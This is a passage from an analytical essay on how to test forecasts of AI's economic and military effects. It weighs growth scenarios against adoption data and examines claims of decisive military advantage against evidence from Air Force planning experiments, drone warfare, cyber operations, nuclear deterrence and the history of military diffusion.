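Korinek and colleagues point out that muted effects today fit both their modest scenario and the early stages of their extreme one, because the scenarios diverge mostly after 2027. Their formula gives the TFP gain for mid-2026 and the start of 2030. The paths below assume that the gain grows at a steady percentage rate between those dates, which simplifies their model.

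| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.25% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| January 2028 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| January 2029 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| January 2030 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |

The scenarios' current paths differ by less than the latest revision to a single year of productivity growth, so forecasters cannot use national statistics to distinguish them. A forecaster who gave the extreme scenario a 10 percent chance should still give it about 10 percent after seeing the 2026 figures. For the same reason, people who expect explosive growth cannot cite the small effects as evidence for it.

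Adoption data are somewhat more useful, because the scenarios already differ in how fast AI must spread. The diffusion share has to double every 42 months in the modest scenario, every 21 in the substantial one and every 16 in the extreme one. The Census share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent between November 2025 and early October 2026, which is a doubling about every 21 months. That matches the substantial scenario, but the share of businesses using AI is a poor measure of how much of their work AI does. If existing users also give AI more work each month, diffusion is growing faster than the Census figure.

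Daly (2026), who heads the San Francisco Federal Reserve, says in *The AI Moment?* that transformations take time and recommends looking for early indicators. Defenders of a forecast should also name a date, because otherwise they can explain away any result as a delay. Goldman Sachs has come close to doing this for jobs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman still expects a wave of AI layoffs and thinks the current market, with little hiring or firing, will last one more year. If the wave has not come by the end of 2027, Goldman will have to give a new reason for the delay or lower its forecast.

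Lag should stop counting as a defense of the extreme scenario in early 2029. If AI had raised TFP by only 2 percent by then, TFP would have to grow by about 12 percent in one year to reach the scenario's level on time. The absence of a boost in 2027 would be much weaker evidence against the scenario, since its projected boost is still below 2 percent at the end of that year.

A forecast of moderate gains over ten years needs more time before it can be judged. Firms that began reorganizing seriously in 2025 or 2026 should have had time to finish by the end of 2028. If they are then no more productive than similar firms, and the industries that use AI most have had no productivity lead for two years, slow reorganization will no longer reasonably explain the gap. Flat productivity across the whole economy at that point would not refute the forecast, because most firms may have started later.

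New models make this harder to judge, because a defender can always say that firms are still adjusting to the latest one. Looking at older models avoids this problem. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by the end of 2028 firms will have had nearly six years to learn to use models at least that good. If they still cannot show savings from work that GPT-4 could do, the time needed to adjust to newer models does not explain the delay.

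Such a result would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect change to take decades. But if AI takes as long as electricity did to transform the economy, forecasts of a boom by 2030 are wrong about the date.

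## Forecasts of military effects

Forecasts that AI will give a decisive military advantage start, like growth forecasts, with an estimate of what AI will be able to do. But to provide that advantage, the AI must be built into weapons or planning tools that an armed force can produce in large numbers, reorganize around and use against an opponent trying to defeat them.

### Claims of decisive advantage

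*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be enough for a decisive advantage, and that the leading country could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them.

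In the *AI 2027* scenario, the country that leads in superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage by default, and the race ends in war, a deal or effective surrender.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals but not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent retaliation, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's data centers before it gets that far.

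RAND, a research organization that often advises the US military, has published more cautious work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind. Mitre presented this as a possibility to plan for, and added that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than discovering it first.

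### How a lead of three years could become thirty

Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War at 20 to 30 years. A lead of one to three years in AI can match that only if AI greatly speeds up military research. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is a speedup of at least ten times. The argument then works like this:

military lead = lead in AI × speedup of military development

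| Lead in AI | Military lead at 2 times the speed | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 3 years | 6 years | 15 years | 30 years |

Even if AI made development ten times faster, a country would need to be two or three years ahead in AI to match the coalition's lead. The best downloadable models currently trail the best closed ones by months, although AI companies also have stronger models they haven't released. The closest measurement of a speedup is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025. That finding concerns AI models, which engineers can test in hours, whereas weapons developers have to build and fire prototypes.

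The formula also treats a new design as a weapon in service. Suppose the leading country needs four years to produce a new weapon and train people to use it, and its rival reaches the same level of AI after three. The rival then has equally good AI for a year before the weapon enters service. Its own version will still come later, but it may find a cheap way to defeat the original in the meantime.

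Aschenbrenner expects production to speed up too, because robots will build factories that build more robots. The essay's forecast of very fast economic growth rests on the same expectation, though Aschenbrenner concedes that many frictions could slow things down. Hendrycks and colleagues give more weight to limits on production. They write that even if superintelligence supplied the plans for a complete missile defense, the speed of building it might still depend on a country's existing industry.

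| Link | What present systems show | What forecasts of dominance assume |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Models finish long software tasks and prove new theorems, but are weaker at judgment | Superintelligence that speeds up military research many times over |
| Weapon or planning tool | AI tools draft usable plans quickly in experiments | AI invents new classes of weapon |
| Production | Factories still depend on workers and suppliers | Robot factories multiply within a few years |
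| Organization | Armed forces get new models quickly but use them unevenly | A whole force reorganizes before its rival catches up |
| Effect on an opponent | Very little evidence for language models | The opponent cannot copy, adapt or retaliate in time |

### What planning experiments have measured

The best public evidence on the second link comes from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments that compare how well people and AI plan during a battle. Both produce a set of "courses of action", which are plans for dealing with one problem, such as which aircraft and weapon to use against a target.

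In the Air Force's 2025 DASH-2 experiment, AI produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams without it, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025). An officer quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gave a smaller difference of ten plans against three, or about 3.3 times as many, so the two accounts must count different things. The officer also said that not all of the AI's plans were completely viable and that people would have to keep checking them.

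DASH-3 followed in the fall of 2025. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026) reports that DASH-3 included tools from six developers and human planners from the United States, Canada and Britain. They worked on problems such as planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft after an attack on a base and defending a disabled ship. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results.

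| Experiment | AI's time | People's time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | 16 minutes for 3 plans | Some of the AI's plans were not fully viable |
| DASH-3 | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best AI tool, 48% for people |

The team saw no hallucinations (invented facts) in DASH-3. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

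The 97 percent is the score of the best of six tools, and the best of several results is usually partly lucky. If every tool had a true rate of 85 percent and produced 30 plans, the best would typically score about 93 percent by chance. Luck of that size can't explain the 49-point gap between the best tool and the humans. But the human score is surprisingly low for professionals, so the conditions may have been harder for them than their usual work.

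A bigger limitation is that the score reflects only whether evaluators considered a plan workable, and a workable plan can still fail against an enemy who expects it. The Air Force also calls the tools "AI" without separating language models from other planning software, so DASH does not measure what a language model adds.

The value of faster planning depends on how long the other steps take. If an airstrike takes six hours from spotting the target to hitting it, cutting the planning from 19 minutes to one shortens the total time by 5 percent. But if the other steps take 15 minutes and the target is a missile launcher that moves after half an hour, a side with AI hits it in 16 minutes, while a side without AI needs 34 and misses. Checking the plans can also use up the time saved. An officer who spends two minutes on each of ten AI plans needs 20 minutes, longer than the people in DASH-2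 took to write three.

### Language models, drones and machine vision

Drones have succeeded in recent wars mostly without AI, although people often credit AI for their success. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, reported after a visit to Ukraine that both sides used drones heavily and that people flew most of them by remote control. Such a drone is useless once the enemy jams its radio link, so both sides have a reason to add software that can finish an attack alone, usually by recognizing the target in camera images. Armed forces were already using this technology, called machine vision, before chatbots became available.

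In a later essay, Scharre (2026) argues that affordable drones and AI are letting smaller states and armed groups challenge the United States, and describes the conflict with Iran as the first example. If Scharre is right, these technologies are now narrowing military gaps instead of widening them. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from AI, since a cheap drone with a human pilot gives a weak state much of the same benefit.

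OpenAI similarly distinguishes general models, which plan and reason, from narrow systems for image recognition or the last phase of targeting. It says that narrow systems are already changing warfare, that general models "may have the greatest potential" to do so, and that the boundary between the two is blurring. OpenAI sells general models, so it has an interest in the claim about their potential.

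Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as the main example. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed experts in the US and Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, AI plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and in helping commanders make decisions, but autonomous machines could be harder to adopt. For now, language models therefore probably affect armed forces mainly through staff work. Their growing use doesn't prove that the analysis or the decisions have improved.

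A study from Wharton's Mack Institute argues that a modest gain in the speed or cost of logistics could significantly change a war's outcome. That is plausible for a long war in which both sides are short of supplies, but it is an argument about logistics in general, not a measurement of what AI saves.

### How armed forces absorb a new technology

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) makes the most detailed case that AI's military effects will be slow. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, meaning one that keeps improving, has many uses and needs other inventions to be fully useful. Electricity had an enormous total effect on armed forces, but it took decades. It gave them radio, searchlights and better control of guns, and it made the factories that supplied them more productive.

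The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers resisted because a captain with a radio had to take orders from people on land. If AI follows electricity's timeline, counted from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects could come as late as the 2050s.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that a country needs a strong civilian industry in a technology to use it well in war. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies and few trained people. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, its army had so little signaling equipment and skill that the Germans could read its marching orders, and about 100,000 Russian soldiers were taken prisoner. Russian submarines of the time were much closer to British standards, which suggests that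 the army's trouble with electricity came more from weak industry than from a general dislike of new technology.

The 2050s are only a rough estimate because they are based on one technology, electricity, and Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that newer technologies produce benefits sooner. Some military uses of electricity also spread early. By 1914, about half of Britain's battle fleet could aim and fire its guns from one central position. Even if AI takes decades to transform armed forces as a whole, a single application of it could decide a battle much sooner.

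The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation spreads according to how much it costs and how much armed forces must reorganize to use it. Few countries have ever run fleets of aircraft carriers, which are expensive and require extensive reorganization. In a 2018 article that Ding and Dafoe quote, Horowitz wrote that AI might spread quickly if companies drive its progress and military versions resemble civilian ones. The first country to use it would then struggle to keep its advantage. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army did not become electrified by owning one generator, and that countries with strong AI industries will benefit more. They disagree with Horowitz about who gains in the long run, but neither account implies sudden dominance.

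Those who expect faster change can answer that software is easier to spread than generators. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of the newest models within 30 days of release, whereas the Navy took 15 years to adopt radio. But an office can have a model for months and barely use it, as many civilian firms do. War on the Rocks argues that military competition depends on how broadly a force integrates a capability, and warns that use could stay confined to the few offices that adopt AI first.

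Fast adoption also makes a lead harder to keep. If the Pentagon can put a new model into service in a month, a rival that obtains the model might do the same. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal the best American models. Anyone who forecasts dominance therefore has to explain why the leader would adopt AI quickly while its rival could neither copy that AI nor catch up.

### Cyber operations

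Hacking is the military use of AI most likely to have a rapid effect, because it needs no factories and an attacker can use a new tool immediately. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to that forecast, argues that hacking will be among the first AI skills to matter in world politics, partly because models are improving quickly at coding.

METR's tests, which include cybersecurity tasks, independently support part of this. The best models' week-long time horizons are good evidence that they have many of the skills hackers need, but weaker evidence that they could successfully attack defended networks. A test task stays the same while the model works on it, whereas defenders notice intruders, shut them out and repair the weakness.

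Breaking into one system is also much easier than disabling all of them. Suppose a country has 200 important systems, and each has a 99 percent chance of getting a security fix in time. The chance that at least one doesn't is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. So an attacker can probably do some damage, even against a careful defender.

The wonder weapon Mitre describes would have to disable every system the defender could use to strike back in cyberspace. Some of those systems may be disconnected from the internet or unknown to the attacker. The attacker also can't rehearse on the real targets without risking discovery, and a defender who discovers the rehearsal may block the attacker's access.

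Defenders can use the same AI to find their own weaknesses first, and heavy investment may eventually favor defenders, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models. But attackers could benefit more than defenders for years before then, since AI may find flaws faster than hospitals or power companies can install the fixes. AI could therefore make cyberattacks far more damaging without giving any country a decisive advantage.

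### Nuclear weapons

James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes the most extreme claim in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even a country with AGI could not safely invade one with nuclear weapons, because it would have to destroy or intercept practically all of those weapons on the first try, without ever having tested the whole operation.

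A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the defender has 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

| Chance of stopping each weapon | Chance of stopping all 100 | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

Aschenbrenner proposes several layers of attack and defense, which would reduce the attacker's risk. But even if drones destroyed 99 percent of the weapons on the ground and interceptors stopped 90 percent of the rest, the attacker would face a 10 percent chance of losing at least one city, as in the last row of the table. As an example of good missile defense, the essay cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped "99%" of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities.

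In practice, the chances for each weapon would not be independent, because a successful attack on the command system might stop all the weapons at once, while a good decoy might save many of them. The attacker would have to rely on simulations to tell which was more likely. Fearon lists ways for the defender to add to the attacker's uncertainty, such as choosing between plans by a coin toss, disconnecting key systems from networks, or smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance.

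Aschenbrenner's remaining reply is that superintelligence might invent something nobody has thought of, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance. No one can rule that out, but no evidence about present AI supports it. Fearon points out that if forecasters may assume any power that physics allows, no one can plan against it.

Fearon's argument applies only to countries that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. It does not rule out what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, in which a country wins conventional wars easily but avoids threatening a nuclear power's survival.

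### Opponents who adapt

The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can decide one short war, but weaker evidence that the lead will last. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) notes that technology alone rarely gives a decisive advantage, and that the American advantage also depended on organization and training. Other countries then invested in ways to erode that advantage. The historian Malkasian writes that Russia and China began gradually adapting their forces after seeing what happened to Iraq.

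Opponents can also respond with numbers. A RAND report from January 2026 examines warfare in which AI has removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes one of its examples, in which 300 excellent autonomous jets, each nine times as effective as an enemy drone, lose to 950 of those drones. The model behind it dates from the First World War and measures a force's strength by the effectiveness of each unit times the square of their number:

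jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000

drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win narrowly, and would win by far more if there were 2,000. Numbers count twice in this model because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The model assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy aircraft. If the jets could fight the drones one at a time and destroy nine for each jet lost, they would beat all 950 and lose about 106 jets. So the result depends on whether the drones can get close enough to fight together.

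*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends using AI in ways that favor large numbers, deception, local decision-making and resistance to cyberattack. If this is right, the country with the best AI could lose to one with slightly worse AI and much larger drone factories.

### Why military forecasts are harder to test

Economists can use the prices of goods and services to add up AI's economic effects, but deterrence and captured territory have no market price. Ding and Dafoe note that the output of military innovation is much harder to measure than that of civilian innovation. Armed forces also keep their best systems secret, and may exaggerate or hide what those systems can do in order to influence rivals.

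Wars between advanced countries are rare, and each differs from the last in terrain, allies and leadership. A country that uses AI and wins may have won because it had better supplies. The loser also replaces whatever failed, so the next war tests AI under different conditions. A firm that uses AI to process invoices faster doesn't have this problem, because no opponent is studying its software and adapting to it.

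Many of the people who make military forecasts have money or budgets at stake. Lawfare noted in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on his essay's thesis. When *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Wang ran Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. The DASH-3 results come from the director of the Air Force team responsible for the program. The claims could still be true, but they would be more credible coming from independent evaluators.

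*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants acted as senior US officials in an imagined AGI crisis. Such exercises show how officials might respond, but not whether AI could have the powers described in the scenario, because the organizers write those powers in themselves.

Untested claims about AGI can be dangerous even if they are wrong. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a weapon that could disarm it next year might attack before then.

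### Exercises and records that would help

A decisive advantage should be easier to detect than a small one. Suppose a planning team without AI beats a standard opponent in half of its simulated battles. If AI raised the team's win rate to 65 percent, researchers would need about 170 battles with AI and 170 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If AI raised it to 90 percent, about 20 of each would be enough. The Air Force could run such a test by extending DASH. It would assign the AI tools at random, let an opposing team fight back, and count victories instead of viable plans. The opponent should have the same AI in some battles, and time between rounds to look for weaknesses.

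Cyber exercises need live defenders for the same reason. The most useful results would be how often an attacking team reached its goal when both sides had the same model, and how that rate changed when the defenders' model was six months older. That change would directly measure the advantage of a six-month lead.

Procurement records can show whether AI is changing production. The US defense budget for 2025 included $1.8 billion for programs directly focused on AI, according to the Mack Institute. That is about 0.2 percent of the total budget of roughly $850 billion. Spending is a poor measure of use, since the military can use cheap software and leave expensive software unused. Better records would show how many autonomous systems military units have received, what each system cost, and how many units train with them every month.

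Field data are valuable because they come from combat against a real enemy. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that the American problem with military AI is institutional rather than technological. The paper uses records of strikes by Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare drones with and without autonomous guidance against the same kinds of target and under the same jamming. They would also need records of failed strikes, which armies have little reason to publish.

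The most direct test of Aschenbrenner's argument is how long weapons take to develop. If AI will compress a century of military progress into a decade, the time from a new requirement to a weapon in service should start to fall sharply, first for software and small drones and later for missiles and ships. Defense ministries already record both dates. If AI research became ten times as fast but new missiles took as long as before, a country three years ahead in AI would still gain a lead of only about three years in missiles.
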